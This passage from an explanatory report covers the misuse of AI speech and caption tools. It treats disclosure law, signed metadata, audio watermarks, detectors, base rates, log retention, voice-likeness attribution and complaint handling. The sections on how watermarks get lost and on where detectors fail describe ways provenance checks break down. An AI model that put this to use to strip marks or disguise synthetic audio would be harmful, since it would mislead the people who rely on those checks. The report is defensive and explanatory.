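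By that reasoning, a news site that posts a video of a council meeting with unreviewed machine-translated subtitles would have to disclose the machine translation. Correcting the spelling would not count as review. The Commission expects reviewers to have relevant knowledge and at least to check the facts. For subtitles, that should mean knowing both languages. If AI rewrites the text after the review, the exemption for reviewed text no longer applies.

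The Act's disclosure rules apply only to AI-generated or AI-altered material, so they do not cover the invented subtitles on Putin's speeches if a person typed them.

### India's partial exemption

India's labelling rules define synthetic media as audio, visual or audio-visual material, so they do not cover text alone. They also exclude transcription that does not "materially alter, distort or misrepresent" the content (quoted in JSA, 2026). Examples of exempt use in the ministry's FAQ include AI subtitles and translating a speech without manipulating its content, according to ThePrint's *AI-assisted content for educational purpose, clarity exempt from synthetic labelling* (2026).

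The exemption does not cover misleading results. *AI Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026), a summary by the law firm Nishith Desai Associates, lists video and audio paired with misleading text captions among the prohibited material. The synthetic-media rules might therefore cover a false quotation laid over footage of the speaker, but they would not cover the same words in a written post. Other duties on unlawful text would still apply to the post, as Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content* notes.

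Treating a clip with a false subtitle as synthetic makes sense from the viewer's side, since people take in the caption and the speaker's face together. It fits less well with India's definition, which concerns synthetic material that people could mistake for a real person or event, because the person and event in such a clip are real. Indian courts would have to decide whether adding text is enough to make the whole clip synthetic. Until they do, a vendor selling a caption editor in India cannot safely assume that typed text is exempt.

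### Keeping the machine transcript

When a user edits a caption, the app can save the recogniser's version beside the new one, so that reviewers can see whether the system or the user supplied a false line. The saved transcript is evidence of who changed what, but only the recording can show what the speaker said, because the recogniser's version can itself be false, as it was in Honolulu.

The vendor should not publish subtitles and the raw transcript side by side by default. Professional subtitlers shorten lines because many viewers read more slowly than people talk, and beside a raw transcript every line would seem to have something missing. Some deaf viewers, however, want every word and resent cuts that hearing people never notice. An app can offer them a full transcript as a separate option.

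A vendor cannot tell falsified captions from corrected ones by measuring how much a user has changed. Correcting the Honolulu caption would take three changes to a seven-word line, or 43 percent. The false subtitle in the councillor's clip takes six changes to a twelve-word sentence, or 50 percent. Changing only "won't" to "will" in that sentence would be one change, about 8 percent, and would do as much damage.

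A more useful test compares the typed words with the sound. The recogniser already estimates how well candidate words fit the audio, so the app could score the user's version the same way and ask the user to check it when the fit is poor. This would not work for translations or shortened subtitles. It would also wrongly flag accurate corrections when the system handles a speaker's accent badly, so the app should let users continue.

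### Flagging doubtful words

The app can highlight words with a low probability and ask the user to listen again. In the mumbled example, it would flag "want to" with a threshold of 60 percent but not 50 percent. A higher threshold also gives users more words to check. An hour of speech at 150 words a minute contains 9,000 words, so flagging 5 percent of them leaves 450 to check, and many users would click past them all.

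Vendors can reduce that number by prioritizing checks on words that can change who said what, such as names, numbers, and negatives like "not" and "won't". The Honolulu caption would have triggered a check because it contained a person's name, however confident the system was. Probability alone doesn't reliably identify invented words, since a fluent phrase can score highly just because it is common.

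A deaf user who captions someone else's video cannot check a flagged line by listening again, so the flag needs to come with alternatives, such as the second most likely wording, and an easy way to send the line to a hearing colleague. Vendors could also show the flags to viewers, for instance by dimming uncertain words. Some deaf viewers would welcome knowing where the captions are weak, but others would find the changing text tiring, so viewers should be able to turn this on or off.

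### Showing that somebody changed the captions

With a notice such as "captions edited by the uploader", viewers of the councillor's clip would have known that the text was not the app's own. But the notice would also appear on every caption that a careful user had corrected, and not on captions whose errors were left alone. Viewers might learn to distrust the better captions. This would hurt deaf viewers most, since they depend on people fixing mistakes.

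A notice about the origin of captions is fairer than one about editing. It can describe the captions as automatic, checked by a person, or translated from Somali. It can also name the translator if the translator agrees, though translators may have good reasons to stay anonymous, especially when they work on political speech. A forger can still choose the wrong description, but the vendor can then act on a specific false statement.

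The notice also has to remain after export. Many editing apps draw captions into the picture, so nobody can later switch them off, enlarge them or replace them. A separate caption file allows all of this and can carry its own description. Vendors should offer one wherever the host platform accepts it. This won't stop a determined forger, who can still draw the text into the picture.

### Keeping the original language available

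A translated video should keep its original audio and, where possible, include a transcript in the original language. The original audio was available throughout the Omar dispute, but few of the people calling for Omar's resignation could have understood it. With a Somali transcript, anyone who reads Somali could have checked the disputed sentence in minutes, and others could have run it through a second translation system. If the two machine translations disagreed, readers still wouldn't know which was right, but they would know which passage to ask a person about.

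The transcript is the only form of the original speech that deaf viewers can use. It also lets translators defend a disputed choice by pointing to the words they translated. But if a machine made the transcript, translators need to be able to correct it first, so that critics don't judge an accurate translation against a faulty transcript.

### Correcting reported errors

YouTube can correct a caption like Napier's for every future viewer because it stores both the video and the captions. An editing app cannot do this once a user has exported the file, but it can correct the stored project, tell the user about the error and offer a new export. It can also add the name or phrase to its tests to keep the system from repeating the mistake for other people.

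Vendors need to check reports of caption and translation errors, because a politician who regrets a remark has a reason to call an accurate caption wrong, and so might an opponent who wants a true statement replaced. A reviewer can settle most disputes over original-language captions by listening to a few seconds of audio. A disputed translation needs a reviewer who knows the language, and the choice may be between two fair versions. In that case, the speaker's preferred wording is a reasonable default.

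While the vendor checks a report, it should hide or flag only the disputed line and leave the other captions in place, because removing the whole track would shut deaf viewers out of the video.

### The councillor's subtitle

The user typed the councillor's false subtitle over a correct caption, so flagging doubtful words would not have helped. Comparing the subtitle with the audio could have prompted a query, but the user would have ignored it. A notice of origin would have helped only if the user had left it on.

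The saved transcript would help most, though only after the damage is done. If the project is on the vendor's servers, the first caption and the typed replacement show that the user invented the line. Without that record, the user could blame the software, and the councillor could not easily prove otherwise. Vendors whose apps run entirely on a phone usually have no such record.

If the app had misheard "won't" as "want to", the flag would have been the best protection and the vendor would have owed the correction. Deaf residents are most at risk in either case because they cannot compare the subtitle with the voice. The council could help them by posting its own checked captions with the original video, as the Kremlin's transcripts helped people check Putin's speeches.

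## Marking outputs and keeping logs

A saved transcript could show that a user invented the councillor's subtitle, but only if somebody knows which vendor to ask. Outsiders first have to find out which tool made the clip, using marks or public detectors, and the vendor then has to find out from its logs which account used the tool. A vendor that marks its files but keeps no logs can confirm that its tool made a clip but not who used it. If the vendor keeps logs but offers no mark or detector, the misquoted person may write to a different company.

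### Signed metadata

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes an open standard for recording how a file was made. These records are known as Content Credentials. When a user exports a clip, a tool that supports the standard writes a short record of what it did, such as generating a voice or changing the captions. It then adds a hash, a code that changes if anything in the picture or sound changes, and signs the record with the vendor's secret key.

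Anyone with a checking program can recalculate the hash and test the signature. If somebody has altered the clip or the record, one of the checks fails. But if somebody has deleted the record, there is nothing to check. Many social networks and messaging apps drop the record when they rebuild uploaded files, and a person who films a screen creates a new file without one. WITNESS (2025), in its comments on India's draft rules, says that AB 853, a 2025 California law, requires AI developers, large platforms and device makers to support and preserve such data.

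Signed metadata can record a change to captions, but an audio mark cannot. In the councillor's case, the metadata could show that somebody edited the subtitles in a particular app, though not that the new words were false.

### Watermarks

An audio watermark is a faint pattern in the sound, so it stays with the clip when the metadata is lost. AudioSeal, which researchers at Meta published in 2024, uses one neural network to add the pattern and another to find it. During training, the researchers damaged the marked sound before passing it to the second network, so the networks learned patterns that survive damage. The detector scores each tiny slice of sound separately, so it can find a marked sentence inside an otherwise genuine recording. According to *HeyGen Voice*, HeyGen builds AudioSeal into the system that delivers its generated speech.

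AudioSeal can also carry a hidden 16-bit message, which allows 65,536 different values, enough to identify a tool or a model version. A vendor that made a million clips a day would run out of values in about an hour and a half if it numbered each one, so it would need its log to trace a clip to an account.

ElevenLabs uses SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind. Fletcher's *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID* reports that the mark survives trimming, speeding up, compression and conversion to another file type. It does not mention playing the clip through a loudspeaker and recording it again. Fletcher also reports that nobody can copy the mark onto audio ElevenLabs did not generate. This matters because a copied mark could make a genuine recording look fake. The article gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

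ElevenLabs hopes to link the two kinds of mark. If a website strips the Content Credentials from a clip, a program could use the watermark to find and reattach them. Fletcher describes this as a possibility, not an existing feature.

The mark also doesn't cover all of ElevenLabs' audio. According to ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*, nothing the company generated before June 2026 carries the mark. ElevenLabs started with speech made by free users and planned to extend the mark to all its audio products, including dubbing, in July. According to the company's *Audio detector*, speech that customers generate through ElevenLabs with other companies' models generally has no mark.

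An outsider also needs the right detector. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a portal, launched in 2025, that checks files for SynthID marks. ElevenLabs also uses SynthID, but Google's checkers in Gemini, Search and Chrome could not yet read the marks in its audio, according to ElevenLabs' *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated*. Someone with a clip of unknown origin therefore has to try one company's detector after another.

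### How watermarks get lost

Ordinary compression, such as MP3, discards parts of the sound that people barely hear. Newer neural codecs convert speech into a compact learned code, round it off and regenerate the sound from the rounded code. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) explains that this process can discard a weak pattern that does not fit the code. The new recording may sound almost the same but no longer contain the watermark.

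*Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) measures how well audio watermarks survive compression. AudioSeal's detector found its mark in every clip after MP3 and AAC compression, but in only 55 to 91 percent of clips after one neural codec, depending on the codec's setting, and in none after another. At the first codec's harshest setting, another watermark, DeltaMark, was still detectable in 96.5 percent of clips, but its whole hidden message was recoverable in only 56.5 percent. A damaged mark may therefore still identify the tool after losing the number that leads to a particular record.

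Watermarks can be lost without an attacker. *CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026) reports that ordinary storage and transmission routinely involve neural codecs and noise-reduction programs, and that existing watermarks added after generation fail under both. It proposes a more robust design. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) found that training a watermark with two well-chosen codecs helped it survive codecs not used in training, with little effect on sound quality. These results are encouraging, but vendors cannot add the improvements to clips already in circulation.

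### Classifiers

A vendor can train a classifier to distinguish the vendor's own output from other recordings by the traces that its voice generator leaves by accident. This is the only one of the three methods that works on clips made before the vendor started marking its files, because it doesn't need a mark.

ElevenLabs reports that on unmodified files from its own system, its classifier has 99 percent precision (the share of flagged clips that came from the tool) and 80 percent recall (the share of the tool's clips that the classifier flags). The company warns that the classifier may wrongly flag other audio or miss altered files, as it missed the phone recording of the Biden robocall.

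ElevenLabs' public detector looks for the watermark first and uses the classifier if it finds none. It gives a positive result if either method does, so anyone who relies on a result should find out which method produced it.

Small edits are hard for detectors to catch. In tests described in *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a general detector of AI speech caught 99.97 percent of fully synthetic clips but only 75 percent of clips that were partly genuine. A tool that replaces a single word in a recording produces partly genuine clips.

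*The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) describes two more fundamental problems. Detectors struggle with speech from types of generator that are new to them, and every detector labels some genuine speech as fake.

| What happens to the clip | Signed metadata | Watermark | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 or AAC compression | Lost unless the program copies it across | Usually survives | Less reliable |
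| Reposting on a social network | Often lost | Usually survives ordinary compression | Less reliable |
| Neural codec | Lost unless the program copies it across | Anything from nearly intact to gone | Uncertain |
| Playing aloud and recording again | Lost | Uncertain | Often weak |
| Only one word is synthetic | Can record the edit | Covers only that word, if the tool marks it | Misses more |

### When half the flags are wrong

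Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the clips it flags if few of the clips it checks came from the vendor's tool. In a hypothetical example, a platform checks 10,000 clips, 100 of which came from the tool. If the detector finds 95 percent of the tool's clips and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, it flags 95 clips correctly and 99 wrongly.

- Correct flags: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False alarms: 9,900 × 0.01 = 99

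The detector flags 194 clips and is right about 95 of them. Although its false-alarm rate is just 1 percent, a moderator who treated every flag as proof would wrong someone in slightly more than half of cases.

The answer changes with the mix of clips and the false-alarm rate:

| Clips checked | From the tool | False-alarm rate | Flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A platform's uploads | 100 in 10,000 | 1% | 194 | 49% |
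| The same, but the tool is rarer | 20 in 10,000 | 1% | 119 | 16% |
| Complaints already sent to the vendor | 5,000 in 10,000 | 1% | 4,800 | 99% |
| A platform's uploads, better detector | 100 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 105 | About 90% |

A detector can therefore be good enough to help with complaints and too weak to screen a whole platform. For the same reason, a precision figure means little without the mix of recordings used in the test. If ElevenLabs had tested its classifier on equal numbers of its own clips and other recordings, 99 percent precision and 80 percent recall would imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.8 percent. On the platform's 10,000 uploads, the classifier would then flag about 80 clips correctly and 79 wrongly. ElevenLabs does not state the mix it used.

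Checking a recording with several companies' detectors raises the chance of a false alarm. If ten vendors each offer a detector with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, and the errors are independent, a genuine recording has about a 10 percent chance of setting off at least one. A watermark detector with a false-alarm rate near zero largely avoids this problem. In the codec tests, AudioSeal's detector gave no false alarms under any of the conditions above. Its only errors were missed watermarks, so a negative result was much weaker evidence than a positive one.

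### What a useful log contains

ElevenLabs says it designed its systems to trace generated content back to the account that made it. It does not publish how the tracing works, so outsiders cannot judge how often it succeeds on a damaged clip. For any vendor, success depends mostly on what it recorded when the user made the clip. A useful record has these fields:

| Field | What it can show in the councillor's case |
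|---|---|
| Time | Whether the user made the file before the clip appeared online |
| Account | The registered name, email address, payment details and network address |
| Input fingerprint | Whether the user started from the council's published video |
| Output fingerprint | Whether the posted clip matches the exported file |
| Text spoken | That somebody typed "The builder has been generous to me" |
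| Consent evidence | Which check the vendor ran, on which voice, and with what result |
| Edits | The original words, their replacements and the order of the changes |

The spoken words are often the best way to trace a clip to the user who made it. Compression, re-recording and reposting can destroy every mark in a clip, but people can still hear the words. A complainant can write them down, and the vendor can search its logs for them. A search for a common sentence will return many innocent users, so the vendor also needs the time and the output fingerprint.

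Consent evidence should include the date, the wording the speaker agreed to and the result of any voice match. A vendor that records only "consent: yes" cannot later show whether the speaker read a statement or the user ticked a box. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner et al., 2026) describes a Turkish voice-cloning service from PatientDesk AI that stores the user's statement of consent with the cloned voice. For clones made from short samples, that statement is the service's only safeguard.

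The vendor can trace the record to an account, but may not be able to identify the person behind the account if it asked only for a name and an email address.

### Exact and perceptual fingerprints

A fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from a file. It takes up far less space than the audio, and nobody can play it back.

An exact fingerprint is a hash like the one in C2PA metadata. A common type has 64 characters, whatever the length of the file. If the fingerprint of a clip on somebody's phone matches one in the log, the two files are identical for all practical purposes, so a match is excellent evidence. But changing any part of the file changes the fingerprint completely. Most host platforms compress uploads, so the fingerprint usually stops matching when the user posts the clip.

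A perceptual fingerprint is a code that describes how a clip sounds, for example by recording how energy rises and falls in different bands of pitch. Similar sounds produce similar codes. In an invented example with 256-bit codes, two unrelated clips would differ in about 128 bits, while a compressed copy might differ from the original in 20. The vendor chooses a limit, such as 60, and treats any pair of codes with fewer differences as a possible match. Real codes are usually longer because the program calculates one for each moment of sound.

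Perceptual fingerprints also have a base-rate problem. If a vendor compares a clip with 180 million stored fingerprints and wrongly matches one pair in a million, it gets 180 false matches. The vendor can use the fingerprints to make a shortlist, then check the shortlist against the text and the time. A cut or an added soundtrack may also prevent a match, so the vendor should calculate fingerprints for short stretches as well as for the whole file.

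### Records are small, audio is large

Suppose a vendor's users make one million short clips a day. A record of each clip's text, codes and account details takes about 1 KB, so the records take up about 1 GB a day. Over 180 days, that is about 180 GB, which fits on a laptop.

If the vendor also keeps 1 MB of audio for each clip, which is roughly a minute of compressed speech, it stores 1 TB a day and 180 TB over the same period. Keeping the audio for only a week takes 7 TB.

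At an illustrative price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing the records costs $3.60 a month and storing the audio costs $3,600. A company with a million clips a day can probably afford either, so cost doesn't justify refusing to keep records. Privacy is a better reason than cost for not keeping the audio.

### How long vendors keep records

China's labelling measures require vendors to keep logs for at least six months on any file they supply without the noticeable label, according to AGORA's translation, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). These are the files that viewers have the most trouble recognising as AI-generated.

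The GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation, lets a company keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires, but sets no number of days. A vendor therefore has to explain why it chose 30 days or 300, and the possibility that the data might be useful later is not a good enough reason. The regulation is stricter about data used to recognise people by their voices.

Companies' own retention periods vary from days to years, partly because they cover different kinds of data. OpenAI publishes one for the logs it uses to monitor abuse by developers' applications. The voice companies ElevenLabs, Listnr AI and LiveKit each state theirs in a *Privacy Policy*. The longest is in the *Privacy Policy* of Kyutai, a French research lab, for a project in which people donate their voices.

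| Company | Data | Stated period |
|---|---|---|
| PatientDesk AI | Recordings uploaded to train a clone | 7 days after training |
| OpenAI | Abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days by default |
| Listnr AI | Uploads; generated clips; server logs | 30 days; 90 days; 12 months |
| LiveKit | Voice samples | Up to 12 months, or longer if a clone still uses them |
| ElevenLabs | Data it generates about a voice | Up to 3 years after the user's last contact |
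| Kyutai | Sentences read to verify the donor | 15 years |

OpenAI may keep logs for longer than these periods to protect others from harm, and ElevenLabs may do so where the law requires or allows it. Listnr AI keeps its server logs longer than its other two kinds of data, but the logs may not include the words a user typed. If they don't, nobody could use them to confirm a quotation after the clip is gone.

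### The dispute over retention

Investigators want long retention because people often discover misuse late. Police arrested the athletic director in the Baltimore County case 99 days after the fake recording of the principal appeared. A vendor that deleted its logs after 30 days and its clips after 90 would have had nothing left unless somebody had asked it to preserve them. A vendor that keeps logs for less than New York's one-year limit on publicity claims may also delete evidence while a claim is still possible. Keeping logs longer also protects honest users, because the logs can show that an accused account did not make a clip.

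Logs also put users' privacy at risk. Some people who have lost their voices speak through a clone, and for them the text log is a transcript of their private conversations. Other users generate letters about their health, rehearse difficult talks or make satire under a false name. Hackers can steal such a log, staff can read it, and a government can demand it. WITNESS argues that marks should serve users and creators "rather than expose them to surveillance". That principle applies even more strongly to logs, which contain names and words.

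Vendors can reduce the conflict between protecting privacy and tracing clips by keeping each kind of data for a different length of time. For example, they could delete audio after a week and text after three months, but keep the fingerprints, time and account number for a year. After three months, the record would reveal little to someone browsing it, but someone who had the clip could still look for a match. The vendor should also limit searches to a few staff members, log each search, and preserve the full record as soon as a complaint arrives. This arrangement would disadvantage people who complain after three months about a clip that no longer matches its fingerprint, since the text would already be deleted.

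User deletions complicate log-keeping. According to ElevenLabs' *Zero Retention Mode (Enterprise)*, a customer can delete a generated clip and its text at any time, although moderation logs may still hold data about it and backups last up to 30 days. Deleting an account also deletes its request history. A forger could use either option to remove evidence, so a vendor needs to decide in advance which records to keep after a user asks for deletion, and tell users.

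ElevenLabs' zero retention mode lets some business customers, mainly in healthcare and banking, send text through its developer interface without the company storing the text, the audio or the account's email address in its request logs. ElevenLabs can refuse the option to customers it considers high-risk. The mode does not cover cloning, dubbing or the editing studio, because those products need stored files. But a customer could still use a stored clone to speak text that ElevenLabs never logs, so the company would know whose voice it had copied but not what the customer had made it say.

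### Tools that log nothing

Some vendors have no logs because their tools run on the user's device. Picovoice's *Privacy policy* describes speech tools that process everything locally. This is best for a doctor dictating notes or a journalist transcribing a source. But if somebody uses a local tool to falsify speech, the vendor cannot help identify them, even under a court order.

A local app can still mark a file by embedding a watermark or signed metadata on export, although a user who controls the software has more opportunity to avoid this. An outsider could use the mark to identify which tool to suspect, but could not trace the file any further with it.

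How much this matters depends on what the local tool can do. Saygili and colleagues openly released a Turkish voice model with 7.6 million parameters, far fewer than most speech models have. It has one voice, which the developers designed, and it cannot clone anyone. A user could make it say something false, but not in a councillor's voice. A vendor could reasonably run captions and fixed voices on the device without a log, and keep cloning on its servers, where it can check for consent and record the use.

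### Tracing by voice likeness

A vendor with a poor log may be tempted to compare the disputed clip with its stored voices instead, much as a consent check compares two recordings, and to suspect the account with the closest match.

Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, tested how often this kind of matching names the wrong person. The study used about 63 hours of recordings from 1,168 Japanese voice actors. For the main test of false accusations, Kato cloned the voices of 65 freelance actors who were not in the reference collection and compared the clones with about 1,100 actors who were, so every match above the threshold was a mistake.

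A general-purpose voice model trained on English matched 46 percent of the clones from one cloning system, and 54 percent from another, to an innocent actor. A model trained on Japanese voice actors reduced these figures to 18 and 14 percent. The error rates were nearly the same for the freelancers' real recordings, at 49 percent with the first model and 17.5 percent with the second, so cloning was not the cause. The errors occurred because many trained voices are similar and each actor performs in several styles.

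Kato also generated 60 voices from written descriptions, without copying anyone's voice. About 17 percent matched a real actor under the English model, and 12 percent under the Japanese one.

Raising the threshold reduced one type of error but increased the other, as it does in consent checks. For clones of actors who were in the collection, a stricter setting of the English model cut wrongful accusations from 19 percent to 0.3 percent, but it also cut correct matches from 68 percent to 14 percent. At the strict setting, the Japanese model matched 57 percent correctly with almost no wrongful accusations.

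Repeating the test is less reassuring than it seems. When clones of one actor pointed to the wrong person, they pointed to the same wrong person more often than chance would predict. An investigator who tested five clips of the same voice might get the same wrong name several times and mistake this for confirmation.

In Kato's comparisons, voice actors were harder to tell apart than members of the general public. Kato notes that no court or platform uses this exact procedure, but the study shows what could happen if a vendor adopted it, especially with a large collection of voices. Kato recommends a separate check for synthetic speech, a model suited to the speakers, and the option of giving no answer. Even then, Kato would use the result to detect possible clones, not to punish anyone automatically.

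Human experts cannot always tell synthetic speech from real speech. In *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), two forensic voice examiners judged whether sentences were genuine or fakes made with an early ElevenLabs model. One examiner recognised every genuine sentence but caught only 4 of 16 fakes. The other caught all 16 fakes but recognised only 5 of 16 genuine sentences. Some fakes also scored as highly as real recordings in their formal voice comparisons, because these comparisons measure whether two voices match, not whether a human spoke. Neither examiner made a mistake with high certainty, but two examiners are too few to show how experts perform in general.

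Another problem with voice matching is that it shows whose voice a clip resembles, but the vendor needs to know who used the tool. Suppose the council had cloned the councillor's voice, with consent, to record bin-collection notices. A search by voice would lead to the council's account even if the forger used another account or another company's tool. Before suspending the council, the vendor should check the account's log for the sentence about the builder and for an output fingerprint that matches the clip.

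## Handling complaints and helping investigations

Marks and logs help a misquoted person only if the vendor uses them soon after a complaint. Suppose the councillor's clip, with the cloned sentence "The builder has been generous to me", appears on a video-sharing site on a Monday evening, and the council votes on the playing field that Thursday. The councillor runs the clip through the vendor's public detector, gets a positive result and writes to the vendor at 9 a.m. on Tuesday.

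### Tuesday, 9 a.m.: the report arrives

A councillor misquoted in a fake clip may have no account with the vendor, and so could not use a complaint form that requires a login. According to ElevenLabs' *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, anyone can use the company's complaint form without logging in. A useful form asks for a copy of the clip, the words falsely attributed to the speaker, a link to a genuine recording and a reply address.

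If the vendor hosts users' projects, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires it to accept such reports. A complete notice includes an explanation of why the content is illegal, its exact location, the sender's name and email address, and a statement of good faith. The host must confirm receipt and decide without undue delay, but the Act sets no fixed deadline. The councillor has never seen the project on the vendor's servers and can only link to the copy on the video site. Staff who reject reports because the link leads to another company's site will turn away most people with a genuine complaint.

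If a notice would let a careful host see, without detailed legal analysis, that content is illegal, the host counts as knowing about the content and must act quickly to keep its safe harbour. A notice that sets a cloned confession beside the council's own video comes close to that standard, but one that disputes whether a shortened quotation is fair does not.

The vendor must also decide whether to check that the complainant is the councillor. An impostor might want to discredit a genuine recording or find out who made a piece of satire. But waiting for a passport scan could take most of Tuesday. The vendor can start work on an unverified report and ask for proof of identity before it reveals anything not already public. YouTube asks for a full legal name on its complaint form and warns that false information may lead to suspension.

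### 10 a.m.: finding and freezing the record

Staff run the detector themselves, then search the log for the sentence about the builder. If they find no match, they should say so, but they should not say that the tool didn't make the file, because damage to the file can destroy a mark and the vendor may already have deleted the text.

If the search returns a shortlist, staff should freeze every record on it before deciding which one is right. Otherwise the user may delete the project, or the vendor may erase the evidence by closing the account. Freezing whole accounts also preserves any earlier imitations that would show a pattern. To protect innocent people on the shortlist, the vendor can copy everything but let staff open only the record that matches the clip.

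Unlike authorities, the councillor cannot require a vendor to preserve records. According to Adobe's *Government and Third-Party Requests for User Data*, the company keeps existing data for 90 days when an agency investigating a crime asks. A European Preservation Order lasts 60 days, and the authority can extend it once by 30 days. A private lawyer may need longer than either period, so the vendor should preserve the record based on the complaint alone and tell the councillor when the preservation period ends.

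### 11 a.m.: the clone, the account or both

The vendor can disable the cloned voice, suspend the account or close it permanently. Disabling the clone prevents further false sentences and does little harm to an honest user, who can have it restored by showing that the councillor agreed. Suspending the account also stops unrelated work, perhaps for a whole company, so it needs stronger evidence, such as a log entry with the exact sentence and a matching fingerprint. The vendor should delete any copy of the clip on its own sharing pages at the same time.

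A suspended user knows that somebody has complained and may start deleting accounts elsewhere. Police sometimes prefer that the vendor delay the suspension for that reason, but the user can make more clips in the meantime.

When the vendor gives the user its reasons, as the DSA requires of hosts, it should name the complainant only where strictly necessary. Withholding the name protects a person with a violent former partner better than it protects the councillor, because the user knows whose voice is in the clip.

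A host in the EU must also promptly tell the police if it learns of a suspected crime that threatens somebody's life or safety. A false admission about gifts from a builder does not meet that test, though a cloned voice urging people to attack the builder probably would. ElevenLabs goes further and says it refers "criminal and other illegal activity" to law enforcement. A policy that broad could expose a satirist to prosecution in places where insulting a politician is a crime.

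### 2 p.m.: the reply

With the vote two days away, the councillor mainly needs a short signed statement from the vendor to show voters, reporters and the video site. It could read: "Our system generated the sentence about the builder on Sunday at 9:14 p.m. It is not a recording." The vendor should say which part it generated, because calling the whole clip fake would be wrong if the rest came from the council's video.

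Streamable, a video-sharing tool, tells police that it will generally confirm the existence of information about a user only after a valid subpoena or order. That rule makes sense for account information, but it makes less sense for confirming whether a vendor's tool made a clip, since a vendor with a public detector already lets anyone check that.

The reply should also include a case number tied to the frozen record. Adobe accepts requests only if they identify a specific account, for example by email address, and a misquoted person has no such identifier. If a vendor accepts its own case number instead, the councillor's lawyer and the police can make a request without identifying the account.

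### Whether to name the user

The councillor will probably ask who did it. If a user breaks India's synthetic-media rules, a provision in force since February 2026 lets the platform disclose that user's identity to a complainant who claims to be the victim or to act for one. WITNESS's *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* objects that the platform needn't warn the user, the user cannot contest the identification, and there is no clear threshold for testing the complainant's claim. WITNESS wants a judge to authorise any disclosure, because people could use the provision to unmask journalists and human rights defenders.

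The rule may also only require platforms to warn users about disclosure, without giving them the power to disclose. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* lists disclosure to victims among the consequences that platforms must warn their users about. The provision also applies only "in accordance with applicable law", so a cautious Indian vendor may decide that it needs a separate legal ground before it gives out a name.

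There is a serious case for telling victims quickly who made a clip. The Baltimore County principal waited more than three months for an arrest, and many victims cannot afford a lawyer. If the councillor had the name, she or he could ask a court on Wednesday to forbid further clips, or show voters that the clip came from a rival's campaign. Somebody whose stalker has cloned their voice may need the name to stay safe.

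But the vendor can confirm the forgery, disable the clone and delete its copies without naming anyone. If the complaint turns out to be false, it can undo each of those steps, but not the disclosure of a name. The complainant might be the builder, posing as the victim of a satirical clip to find out who made it. WITNESS therefore has the better argument about names, provided that courts can act quickly. In the meantime, the vendor can pass a message from the councillor to the user without identifying either to the other.

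### Wednesday: copies on other services

By Wednesday the clip is on the video site and in several private chat groups. The vendor cannot delete any of these copies or find the ones in the chats. It can report the public copy to the host and attach its signed statement. It can also share a fingerprint of the clip so the host can look for reposts. It doesn't need to give the host the user's name.

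Host platforms now offer tools of their own:

- **YouTube.** In September 2026 the company announced that its likeness detection, which looks for AI copies of enrolled people, would also use voice. Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, describes voice as an extra layer to make matches more accurate, and Stout, in *Made on YouTube 2026*, reported that it would follow the mobile version. On December 8, Bell (2026), in *Anyone with a YouTube account can now enroll in its deepfake detection feature*, reported that enrolment had opened to every account holder through the mobile app.
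- **TikTok.** Its tool, which arrived in November, is aimed at politicians, according to Euronews' *TikTok rolls out deepfake detection tool for public figures* (2026). Whether a town councillor counts as a public figure depends on TikTok.

YouTube's tool is therefore open to private people such as teachers, whom block lists do not cover. But they have to enrol, and each company searches only its own service. If YouTube uses voice only to support a face match, a cloned voice over unrelated footage may go undetected. A search for copied faces and voices would also miss the councillor's other clip, where only the subtitle is false.

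YouTube tells the uploader where in the video the complainant's personal information appears, but not who complained. The uploader can dispute a likeness claim under one of four categories (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*). YouTube does not give a strike, the penalty that counts towards closing a channel, for a blocked video. That is fair to people who make a mistake, but it does little to deter a forger from uploading another clip after YouTube blocks one.

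India requires companies to act on court or government orders within three hours, down from 36. The limit applies to whichever company receives the order and stores the copy, so it covers the video site for the public clip and the vendor only for files on its own servers. A letter from the councillor does not trigger this limit, but it can trigger the two-hour limit for impersonation complaints.

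The same three-hour deadline applies to child abuse material and to alleged defamation. WITNESS accepts the need for speed with sexual images, where each view adds to the harm, but argues that a single deadline encourages platforms to remove first and review later. According to The Week's *From draft to notification* (2026), the rules keep the Indian Supreme Court's model of acting on formal notice but change how it works in practice. Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) reports that many agencies and state governments can issue takedown notices through one portal, with little transparency. An official embarrassed by a genuine recording could call it a deepfake and have it removed before a vote.

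### What American police and courts can obtain

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs much of what online services may disclose about their users. It covers messaging services and companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public. A cloud editor fits the second description well, and Adobe treats the Act as applying to its North American users.

The Act protects content held for storage or processing only if the company is not allowed to use that content for other purposes. ElevenLabs' terms outside Europe let it use customers' content to improve its services, so a lawyer could argue that the Act does not protect that content. No court appears to have ruled on this argument for an editing or voice-cloning app. If the argument succeeded, the councillor could seek the typed script with an ordinary civil subpoena.

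If the Act does apply, the police need stronger legal authority to get more private data. They can get basic account details with a subpoena, which an agency can sometimes issue without a judge. Other records require a court order based on "specific and articulable facts", according to the legal text reprinted in HackerNoon's *The pyramidal structure governing access of user data by law enforcement agencies*. The Act lets investigators get some content with less than a warrant if they notify the user, but Adobe requires a warrant for any content.

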